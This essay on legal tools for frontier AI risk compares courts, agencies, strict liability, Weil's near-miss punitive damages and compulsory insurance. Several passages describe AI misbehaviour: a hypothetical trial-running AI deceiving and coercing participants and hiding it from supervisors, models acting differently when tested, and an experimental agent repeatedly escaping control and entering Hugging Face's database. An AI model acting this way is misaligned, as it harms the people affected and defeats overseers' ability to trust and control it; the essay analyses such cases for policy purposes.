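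Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Courts act only after someone claims harm, while an agency has to inspect careful and careless firms alike every year, even if nothing goes wrong. In the first example, the precaution has a net benefit of $30 million, so a regulator that spent $40 million to secure it would waste money. But only a few companies train frontier models, and an agency's budget would be tiny compared with a possible loss of trillions of dollars. Although cost is a good reason not to inspect every spam filter, it is a weak reason to leave frontier models entirely to the courts.

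A government can use both courts and regulators. Shavell (1983) showed formally, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, that this is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone can fail because the regulator doesn't know enough about the risk. Liability alone can fail because injurers who may escape suit or be unable to pay have too little incentive to reduce it.

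A regulator might require every developer to spend the same amount on security, based on the average risk. That would be too little for a developer with an unusually dangerous model, but the threat of liability could lead it to spend more. Gillette and Krier raise a similar point against proposals to excuse firms from liability if they obey regulations. A standard that suits the average firm is too lax for one that can improve safety cheaply, and without liability that firm has no reason to do better. They add that liability could push firms with high safety costs to spend too much.

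### Whether courts deter too much or too little

The four tests assume that courts and agencies do their jobs reasonably well. Huber thought that American courts handled private risks adequately but public risks badly. A jury sees the injured plaintiff but not the people a product has helped, and it tends to distrust new technology. If large damages drive a new product off the market, people go back to the older one, which may be more dangerous but doesn't frighten people. Huber concluded that courts should defer to expert agencies, which can compare a new risk with the risks it replaces.

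Lawsuits can drive a product off the market even if courts later find too little evidence that it caused harm. Bendectin, prescribed for nausea in pregnancy, was the only such drug on the American market. So many people sued over it that its manufacturer withdrew it and agreed to a $120 million class settlement. But in 1987 and 1988, two federal appeals courts found insufficient evidence that it caused birth defects. Gillette and Krier cite these rulings as a sign that courts don't always side with victims. This is fair, but the rulings came too late to keep the drug on sale.

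Gillette and Krier's main reply to Huber is that he looked only at the cases that reach a courtroom. They call bias in how courts handle those cases "process bias" and bias in who gets to court "access bias". Public risks tend to harm many people slightly, cause harm long after exposure, or come from sources that are hard to identify. Each victim may have too little at stake to sue, and can hope to benefit from somebody else's lawsuit without paying for it.

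Lawyers who bring class actions for a share of the award only partly solve this problem. In an example from Gillette and Krier, a lawyer who expects to spend $500,000 on a case and would keep a quarter of any award will refuse the case unless the expected award exceeds $2 million. A claim worth $1.5 million would go unfiled, even though it is worth three times the lawyer's costs.

If too few victims sue, generous treatment of those who do might bring total damages up to roughly the right level. A company that expects to face only half the valid claims against it, but to pay double in each, has about the right incentive to prevent harm. Gillette and Krier admit that nobody had measured either bias. They also include an objection from the law professor Richard Craswell that the errors may add up instead of cancelling out.

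Suppose careless firms pay for half the accidents they cause, and courts wrongly make careful firms pay for a fifth of theirs. Taking care then reduces a firm's chance of paying after an accident only from 50 to 20 per cent. Under a perfect court, taking care would reduce it from 100 per cent to zero. The wrongful judgments make liability look tougher but weaken the reason to be careful. Larger awards against careless firms would strengthen that reason.

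This objection matters for AI because courts may find it hard to tell careful developers from careless ones. Getting into court may be easier than it was for pollution victims, because a state attorney general can sue without recruiting victims or earning a fee, as California did over the Hugging Face incident. Lawsuits also have a use apart from the money. Gillette (1990), in *Institutional Biases in the Legal System's Risk Assessments*, calls injured people who sue "private attorneys-general" because they have a reason to argue in public that a technology was not worth its risk.

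Agencies also have biases. An agency can in theory start an investigation without waiting for a victim, but it learns much of what it knows from the people who contact it. The companies it regulates can do this more easily because they are few, rich and organised, while the public is scattered and busy with other things. Gillette and Krier therefore expect agencies to drift towards the producers, even without bribery. A single victim can sue for damages, but hardly anyone would find it worthwhile to lobby an agency alone. This bias seems especially worrying for frontier AI, which has very few producers and could harm everyone.

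Regulators can also be biased toward caution. A drug regulator may reject a useful medicine because officials get the blame for visible side effects, while few people notice the patients who would have recovered with it. Gillette and Krier think industry pressure usually wears this caution away, particularly when the harm would appear only after the officials have left.

Even honest and independent experts may accept more public risk than the public wants, because the two groups mean different things by "risk". Experts mostly count expected deaths, and treat a thousand deaths in one accident as equal to a thousand scattered ones. Around 1990, Americans placed radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites among their top health concerns, while experts at the Environmental Protection Agency thought neither deserved a high level of concern. The public may have been misinformed, or may have cared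 about who imposed the risk and whether anyone could escape it. More technical training would not teach an official how much weight to give those concerns.

Gillette and Krier show that Huber did not prove his case for deferring to agencies, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown courts to be good at managing public risk. Huber wanted courts to defer only where an agency had already examined a risk thoroughly, so his argument doesn't justify weakening liability in a country that has no such agency for AI.

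### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer added legislatures to the comparison. He thought legislatures were suited to setting goals, agencies to judging whether particular systems are safe, and courts to deciding who is responsible for a particular accident. He later built this division into his proposal for an AI agency.

Legislatures have the best democratic claim to decide on the public's behalf, because voters can remove legislators whose decisions they dislike. This matters for questions of value, such as how much risk to accept and whether soldiers or police may ever leave certain decisions to machines. Scherer recognised that this picture is idealised. In 2012 the Democratic Party's congressional campaign committee recommended that new members spend four or five hours a day on calls to raise money and support, about twice the time it recommended for hearings and votes.

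Agency staff don't have to raise money or win elections, so they can be more independent, but the public has less control over them. Questions of value remain questions of value when a legislature hands them to an agency. The legislature can keep some control through budgets and hearings, or take the power back.

Scherer argued, with reservations, that agencies have an advantage in expertise over legislatures and courts. Legislators deal with every subject and often depend on lobbyists for technical advice. Judges hear experts chosen by the parties, and a party with enough money can nearly always find one who agrees with it. An agency can hire specialists who work on one problem all year. But few people understand a new technology, companies can pay them more, and today's specialists may not understand the next generation of systems. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging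 Technologies on Scherer's article adds that if AI systems do things nobody anticipated, an agency's experts may be poorly placed to declare them safe.

Courts have one advantage in finding facts, which is that a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents about a particular failure, in much more detail than a legislative hearing usually produces. But this evidence is narrow. Lawyers choose cases they expect to win or settle well, so Scherer thought they might concentrate on visible products such as driverless cars, even if other systems were more dangerous. A trial about one crash also provides little evidence about the crashes a system has prevented.

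Legislatures and agencies can act before anyone is hurt, while courts generally can't. After the first accident, the higher courts may take years to settle the rules, which may still differ from state to state. But agencies can be slow too. Before making a rule, a US federal agency normally has to analyse the rule's effects, get approval from a White House office and invite public comments, and by then the product may be obsolete. Scherer suggested that agencies could meanwhile publish safety information and voluntary standards.

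Slowness matters less if the law is general enough to cover new technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) disputes demands to "future proof" the law against AI and warns against laws written for particular technologies. The duty to take reasonable care, for example, doesn't need redrafting whenever a new model appears. But someone still has to suffer harm before a court can apply it, which is tolerable when the risk is a bad investment tip and much less so when it is a pathogen.

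Scherer also preferred national legislatures to state ones because he thought a single state could regulate only a small part of such scattered research. Frontier development is now concentrated in a few companies, so a state that is home to a large developer can affect a good share of the field, though it still can't regulate a laboratory in another country.

### Extra precaution against the worst case

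Shavell's tests require multiplying a disaster's probability by the loss it would cause, but nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose that delaying a model for a year would sacrifice $10 billion in benefits and remove some chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The delay is worth its cost on average if that chance is above 1 in 100. If credible estimates of the chance range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000, the calculation cannot determine whether the delay is worthwhile.

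One alternative is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of the delay is losing $10 billion and the worst outcome of release is losing $1 trillion, so maximin favors the delay, and no probability estimate is needed. But it would also favor the delay if the benefits lost were $900 billion and the chance of disaster were one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed maximin consistently would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane might crash on the way.

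In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever serious harm is possible, contradicts itself because regulation creates risks too. Banning a model might prevent an engineered epidemic, but it might also delay a vaccine against a natural one. Huber made a similar point about the older risks that new technology replaces.

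In *Maximin*, a 2020 article, Sunstein called the maximin rule a terrible idea for most regulation but thought it could make sense when the worst case is extremely bad and officials can't assign probabilities. Even then, he thought they should hesitate if precaution would be very expensive or would give up enormous gains. He noted that a new technology may bring a small chance of a "miracle" as well as of a disaster.

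The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a similar exception in 2006, using conditions he took from John Rawls. On his view, maximin is reasonable if there are no reliable probabilities, if the worst outcome is unacceptable, and if people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Frontier AI arguably meets the first two conditions, but people disagree about how much the gains matter. A long delay will seem much worse to someone who expects AI to cure most cancers than to someone who expects better chatbots.

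Other critics object to Sunstein's trust in experts. Reviewing *Laws of Fear* in 2006, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues argued that people's fears often express their values and are not simply mistakes about probability, so leaving decisions to expert agencies can bypass a democratic disagreement. Gillette and Krier made a similar point about what the public means by "risk". This criticism doesn't show that the public's fears are accurate, and a government that followed those fears could easily spend money on the wrong dangers.

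The argument for extra precaution is stronger when harm cannot be reversed. Societies usually learn to manage a technology from its accidents, but Gillette and Krier point out that this helps little when the damage is permanent. A delay has drawbacks but leaves the choice open, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. This argument best supports a short delay that would produce useful evidence. It is weaker for an indefinite ban, which might itself cause permanent losses.

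A court could rarely impose this kind of delay by itself, because it usually needs an actual or imminent injury before it can act. A legislature would have to order the delay or authorise an agency to do so, and specify how much evidence of danger is enough to justify it. The House bill's balancing test would still require someone to estimate the probability of harm.

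## Liability for harm

In the United States, anyone injured by an AI model can already sue its developer. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers large-scale harm, whether models cause it themselves or people use them to cause it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the subject further and discusses the first lawsuits over chatbots. In his view, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates.

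### What a plaintiff must prove

Lawyers call the failure to take reasonable care a breach. In August 2025 the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that one of its chatbots had encouraged him. The estate says OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week to launch before Google. OpenAI says the model passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health. A jury can weigh such claims without understanding how the model works, much as juries in car cases look at accident rates and company policies. But the plaintiff may need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts used to work for the frontier developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

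He proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a user to commit suicide, judges should let the jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone. Courts already allow this for accidents that ordinarily happen through negligence, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). A California statute also bars developers from using the defence that their AI acted autonomously.

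The plaintiff must then prove causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If a developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for stricter liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks causation will be hard to prove because models are so opaque.

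Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, as they did for asbestos victims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That inference helps a victim who knows which model was involved, but it helps much less when the victim can't show that an attacker used AI at all.

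Several companies may also share the blame if one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that in many states the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them. That company then has to recover the others' shares.

When a criminal uses an AI system to harm someone, one question is whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. Courts are wary of holding sellers liable for what their customers do. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, notes that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers have valid driving licences. Some people in the AI industry seem to think that developers should likewise have no duty to guard against misuse. Ramakrishnan calls this view indefensible, but he leaves open how far the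 duty should extend.

Negligence law also gives little protection against pure economic loss, meaning lost money without bodily injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan thinks nobody would be liable in negligence under current law if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauded a customer. A cyberattack could cause billions of dollars in such losses. The American Law Institute is drafting principles on AI liability, but the project will concentrate on bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

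Product liability can be easier for plaintiffs because parts of it don't require proof of carelessness. Courts haven't settled whether a model is a "product". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one and refused to dismiss the case. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related suits, so the ruling remains a single trial court's decision. Product liability mainly covers things that companies sell or distribute commercially. According to Ramakrishnan, it wouldn't cover theft of weights, many free releases of weights, or a model that escapes from an internal test.

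### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to activities that are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Weil argues that courts should also apply it to the creation of "powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand".

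Weil's main reason for favoring strict liability is that courts in negligence cases look at how carefully someone acted, and seldom at whether they should have acted at all. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. So a developer could take every standard precaution, release a model that is still dangerous, and owe nothing for the harm it causes. Weil thinks this is likely even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. Strict liability would give the developer a financial reason to look for better precautions or delay the release.

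Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly find that releasing a model was itself careless. That seems right in principle, but such a claim would be much harder to win against a model that millions of people use safely than against a drug nobody should take.

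The analogy with dynamite has legal difficulties too. A blasting company sets off its own explosives, whereas a developer often supplies a tool that somebody else misuses. For this reason, courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, strictly liable. Under the *Restatement*, an activity in common use also can't count as abnormally dangerous, and more companies may soon be able to build dangerous models. A legislature could override both rules.

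A strict liability rule would still have to specify which harms it covers. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to rob a crypto wallet, and he doubts that anyone would want the developer to pay. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities avoids that result, but it is hard to define which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously presumably does. The ability to find flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because defenders need it as much as attackers do.

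Strict liability could also make models less useful. Suppose that answering a certain medical question is worth $50 to the user, earns the developer $1 and does $5 of harm on average. Society gains from the answer, but a strictly liable developer would lose an average of $4 per answer and would train the model to refuse. Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing if a court found the answer reasonable. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should subsidise beneficial AI instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's calculation about this question, because the developer could take the money and still have the model refuse to answer.

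When the possible harm is greater than everything the developer owns, negligence can even produce more care than strict liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose between three levels of precaution:

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million |
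| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic precautions are cheapest for the developer, at $60 million including expected damages. The advanced ones cost $75 million, also including expected damages. But if courts treat the advanced precautions as reasonable care, a developer that adopts them owes nothing after a disaster. It will then spend $50 million on the advanced precautions rather than face an expected total of $60 million with the basic ones.

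This advantage has a limit. If courts demanded the comprehensive precautions, the developer would compare their $200 million cost with the same $60 million and go back to the basic ones. Yet moving from advanced to comprehensive precautions would reduce expected harm by $800 million for an extra $150 million.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to make developers pay punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, when they cause a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. These damages would cover the catastrophic risks he calls uninsurable, where the harm would be so large that nobody could enforce an award for it, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts would have stopped working. In his 2024 paper he argues that such risks make up most of the expected harm from AI.

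Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Nobody intended the system to behave like this, and a system with broader goals might have kept its behaviour hidden until it could do far more damage. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. (Weil's paper also discusses a law that would divert part of such awards into an AI safety fund.)

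The award should also depend on how likely the near miss was. A one-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion in harm is an expected harm of $10 million. If a related near miss has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and the developer has to pay $10 million when it does, the developer's expected payment is only $100,000. For the expected payment to match the expected harm, the award must be about $1 billion.

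Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the amount each plaintiff should receive:

**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or deploying the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
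- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against the injury also reduce that risk.
- EA is the average of this elasticity over all the compensable harms.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.

The formula gives the $1 billion award if the near miss would do $5 million of harm. At a 1-in-100 chance, CT is $50,000. Dividing CP by CT gives 100, and multiplying by the $10 million for N gives $1 billion. With only one kind of near miss, EP and EA are equal and cancel.

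If the example includes a second accident, equally likely and equally costly, in which an agent pays the wrong invoices, CT doubles to $100,000. Without the elasticities, each accident would carry an award of $500 million. But preventing deception might reduce the catastrophic risk proportionally (an EP of 1), while preventing invoice errors might hardly affect it (an EP of 0.2). The average EP is 0.6, so the award for deception rises to about $833 million and the award for invoice errors falls to about $167 million. The developer's expected payment is still $10 million, but most of it is now for deception, the failure that could lead to a catastrophe.

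Weil inconsistently defines CT as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm that the system actually did. If CT is the actual harm, the victims in the first example together receive $10 million, however unlikely the accident was, and the developer's expected payment falls back to $100,000. The clinical trial calculation has the same weakness unless the near miss was almost certain to happen. Using expected harm gives the right incentive, but the jury must then estimate the chance of the near miss as well as the chance of the catastrophe.

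### How often near misses happen

Weil accepts that his plan won't work if near misses are rare, because punitive damages can cover a harm only as large as the largest insurable amount multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. In an interview with AXRP, he said that current insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. At that limit, the plan could cover catastrophes of up to $10 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses for each one, but only up to $100 billion if there were ten.

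The billion-dollar example assumes 10,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and even that ratio is too low for human extinction. The AXRP interviewer mentioned that American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which would make eight billion lives worth $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion, so if the near miss had a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the award would have to be $8 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the award would again be uncollectable.

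In 2024 Weil saw no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare. The incidents of 2026 support him on escapes during testing. But a system might behave well until it can do great harm, and the first successful biological attack may itself be a catastrophe.

### Preventing or hiding only the small accidents

A developer might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledged this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and gave it as the reason the formula should weight elasticity heavily. CT also helps, because if the developer halves the chance of the near miss without reducing N, CT halves and the award doubles to $2 billion, so the developer's expected punitive payment stays the same. This no longer works if the awards become too large to collect or the developer eliminates near misses.

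It is harder to stop developers from hiding accidents. A company that investigates its own failures creates evidence that plaintiffs can use, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability of any kind therefore discourages developers from investigating. Billion-dollar awards would presumably discourage them further. He suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to discover or disclose the harm they cause. Directors could also be held personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had employed no independent investigators.

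### What the jury would have to estimate

Experts disagree widely about N. If one witness puts the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 100,000 and another at one in 10 million, the award could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion.

Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, and the chance that it would if it could. Multiplying these two chances by the harm, then adding up the results for all the routes, gives a minimum for N. The accuracy of this minimum depends on both probabilities, and the second seems especially hard to measure for a model that may behave differently in tests.

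Weil answers that regulators have to make similar guesses when they decide how strict to be, and to do so before any accident has shown how the system fails. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator can sometimes require a cheap precaution without putting a dollar value on the risk, whereas a jury has to set an amount.

He is also fairly relaxed about random errors, and told AXRP that the incentive will be about right as long as juries aren't systematically biased. But that holds only if developers can pay the largest awards. If one jury in twenty awarded $20 billion and the others awarded nothing, the average award would be $1 billion, but a company worth $5 billion would expect to pay only $250 million.

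### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts would refuse most of these awards today because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. He thinks state courts have the power to drop this requirement for uninsurable risks, and that legislation could also do so.

The Constitution's due process clause is a firmer obstacle, because courts rely on it to limit the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The ratio is 200 to 1 in the clinical trial, as it is for a $1 billion award after a $5 million accident. Weil says that some precedents support high ratios, and that his awards serve an accepted purpose, which is to add deterrence when compensatory damages deter too little. Judges might agree, but if they didn't, an ordinary statute couldn't remove the constitutional limit. If they capped the ratio at, say,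 10 to 1, the $1 billion award would shrink to $50 million, and the developer would expect to pay $500,000 for a risk worth $10 million.

### Tort as centrepiece or supplement

Weil was answering an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. As he summarises them, they argued that tort law can't handle very large harms, changes too slowly, and may not restrain developers that misjudge their own risks. Weil would address the slowness with a statute that announces the liability rules in advance. Because developers may misjudge their risks, he would also require them to carry insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has a say before deployment.

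Weil's better argument is that nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable model safe, so the companies with the most expertise should have a reason to work out how. This is a good argument for keeping liability alongside regulation, but a weaker one for relying mainly on liability. *The limits of liability* (2024) lists several problems that lawsuits can't solve. Companies do too little safety research because their rivals can use the results for free. They may move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that develop AI themselves can often claim immunity. Nobody could realistically sue a developer for publishing information that helped its competitors catch up and set off a careless race.

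By 2026 Ramakrishnan was calling liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", partly because a company facing a ruinous claim has little left to lose. It might rush to build a more powerful system in the hope of earning enough to survive. An economic model by Chen and colleagues also supports combining liability with regulation. In the model, making developers pay more than the value of ordinary losses can improve welfare, but liability can't produce fully efficient research into reducing extreme risks, and regulating those risks can do better.

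The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Weil told AXRP that safety rules may be useful as long as they don't take away the right to sue.

### Whether lawsuits deter

These proposals assume that the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do. The evidence is mostly indirect. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who wrote in 2019 that several studies had found reputational harm from litigation to be a stronger deterrent than the financial penalty. Fitzpatrick cited works from 1983 and 1993, and the later one was about criminal fraud. If the same is true of AI accidents, a public trial may matter more than the exact size of the award, and Weil's careful calibration of it would matter less.

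Ramakrishnan cites two other studies on the practical effects of liability. Conor Dwyer Reynolds found in 2016 that investigations by private plaintiffs' lawyers helped bring about car recalls. Nora Freeman Engstrom wrote in 2015 that after Congress shielded vaccine manufacturers from liability, vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines won approval. If the shield caused this, liability had been deterring companies from developing useful vaccines.

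None of this shows that companies respond to liability by reducing rare, enormous risks. Legal scholars who study toxic substances have argued that manufacturers may instead avoid testing their products, since the results could help someone sue them. It would be particularly bad if a frontier developer did this, because outsiders depend on its tests to learn what a model can do.

### Applying the rules to Cases A and B

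In Case A, the intrusion into Hugging Face, carelessness would be fairly easy to argue, given the warning signs OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June. Causation is also unusually clear, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning and no human criminal came between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. Product liability probably wouldn't apply to the experimental model, which OpenAI says was for internal use only.

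Ramakrishnan thinks current tort law offers no compensation to a company that has to pay for an investigation and better protection because a model keeps entering its database without damaging anything. Hugging Face's losses may be much the same. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges could create a new duty of care by borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law on unauthorised access to computers.

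Apart from that, Case A is very close to the near misses Weil has in mind. It did little damage, and a similar failure could have done much more. Suppose that OpenAI's tests created $2 billion in expected catastrophic harm and led to 80 losses of control, roughly the number California alleges. If all 80 led to equal claims, punitive damages would be $25 million per claim. But many of them may have hurt nobody outside the company. If only four had victims who could sue, punitive damages would have to be $500 million per case.

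The lawyers would also argue about elasticity. OpenAI could perhaps have made the intrusion less likely by removing the tasks that none of its models had solved, but this might do little to reduce the wider danger of losing control of agents. Better monitoring would probably reduce both risks.

Victims would have a much harder time in Case B, where a stranger uses an altered open-weight model to make a pathogen. They would need to show that the stranger used this particular model and probably couldn't have succeeded without it. The model would have run on a private computer, so the developer would have no record of its use. Ramakrishnan notes that this difficulty gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release.

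The developer would also argue that someone else committed the crime. This seems a poor defence if the developer knew how cheaply people could remove the safeguards, and Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold it liable. A judge might still rule that the developer owed the victims no duty. Even if the plaintiffs won, damages of $10 million for each of 5,000 deaths would come to $50 billion, five times what Weil says insurers will usually cover.

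Near-miss damages would help only if smaller accidents came before a catastrophe. The most useful warning in Case B would be a failed attack, for instance if the police arrested someone with a half-made pathogen. But nobody would have been hurt, so there would be no lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages.

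## Compulsory insurance and government backstops

The compulsory insurance that Weil wants for developers can ensure there is money for victims. It can also make the insured company more careful, because the insurer loses money when the company has an accident.

Insurance pays for losses up to the limit of the policy. It is less certain to prevent them, because a company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Cristian Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

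### How an insurer can regulate

An insurer's most obvious tool for reducing risk is the premium. If the firm worth $5 billion with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm had to insure the full amount, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $100 million. If the insurer could see that the firm had taken the $20 million precaution, which halves the risk, it would cut the premium to $50 million, so the firm would take the precaution. If the insurer couldn't tell, the precaution wouldn't lower the premium. Without insurance, it would at least have reduced the firm's expected liability by $2.5 million. Insurance that didn't reward precautions would therefore pay victims in full but slightly weaken the firm's incentive to prevent the disaster.

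Insurers can set conditions for cover. Some cyber insurers, for example, refuse to cover a company unless its staff use multi-factor authentication. Insurers can also inspect a company, require it to pay a deductible, or reject a claim if it broke the terms of the policy. If the law makes insurance compulsory, an insurer can stop a company from operating by refusing to cover it.

Some insurers have gone further and changed the technology. In 1894, American property insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify electrical equipment. Lawmakers later wrote some of its standards into building and electrical codes. Car insurers paid for crash research and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

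### The Price-Anderson Act

AI proposals most often borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, gives the figures as of July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

The owner of each nuclear site must first buy $500 million of private insurance. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site, or about $1.1 million for a site with a single reactor. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The $500 million limit applies to the lifetime of the policy, not to each accident.

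If an accident costs more than the first layer covers, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, wherever the accident happened. They pay up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion altogether. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident. If that still isn't enough, a 5 per cent surcharge adds about $7.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total, including the first layer, at about $16.3 billion.

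That total is also the cap on the industry's liability. Above it, the Act promises only that Congress will consider paying victims more, and it doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait for the money below the cap, because owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

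In return for the cap on their liability, reactor owners accept responsibility for all nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. This means victims know whom to sue and have less to prove. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers don't cover them unintentionally.

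The scheme worked well in its largest test so far. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But no American accident has ever exhausted the first layer of coverage, so the rest of the scheme is untested. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American liability cap for a similar three-reactor accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle the remaining damage.

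### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few producers, and one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them. A legislature could copy nuclear law's rule that makes one company liable for an entire accident, which would settle some of the disputes between the companies that trained, adapted and sold a model.

Retrospective payments would work differently with so few companies. If five developers agreed to share a $10 billion loss equally, each would pay $2 billion no matter which of them caused the accident, so each would have a strong reason to check on the others' safety beforehand. In a pool of 95 reactors, the owner of any one has much less at stake in the others. But a pool of five spreads a loss less widely, and its members would have to pay just after an AI disaster, when investors might be abandoning the whole industry.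 Electricity companies are less exposed to this problem because people still need electricity after a nuclear accident.

Nuclear insurers also know roughly what they are insuring against. A reactor can overheat and release radioactive material from a known place, and engineers can inspect the parts that would have to fail. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers and uses their inspections to set premiums. An AI insurer could inspect a developer's security and monitoring, but it would have no settled list of possible accidents and no equivalent of radiation for tracing harm to its source. In Case B, the pathogen made with an open-weight model, victims would have difficulty proving which model the attacker used, which would protect both the developer and its insurer.

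Price-Anderson depends on a regulator that licenses reactors and can make insurance a condition of the licence. No American agency licenses frontier models. A legislature could require insurance without licensing, but it would still need an agency or other body to decide which developers must have it and what counts as adequate cover.

Catastrophic AI risk is more expensive to insure than nuclear risk because it is more uncertain. The average nuclear site pays about 0.3 per cent of the policy limit each year. Insurers told Trout that they might cover an AI developer's catastrophic risks for 6 to 10 per cent, at least 20 times as much, but only up to a few hundred million dollars. He expects that hardly anyone would sell cover above $500 million.

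### What insurers were selling in 2026

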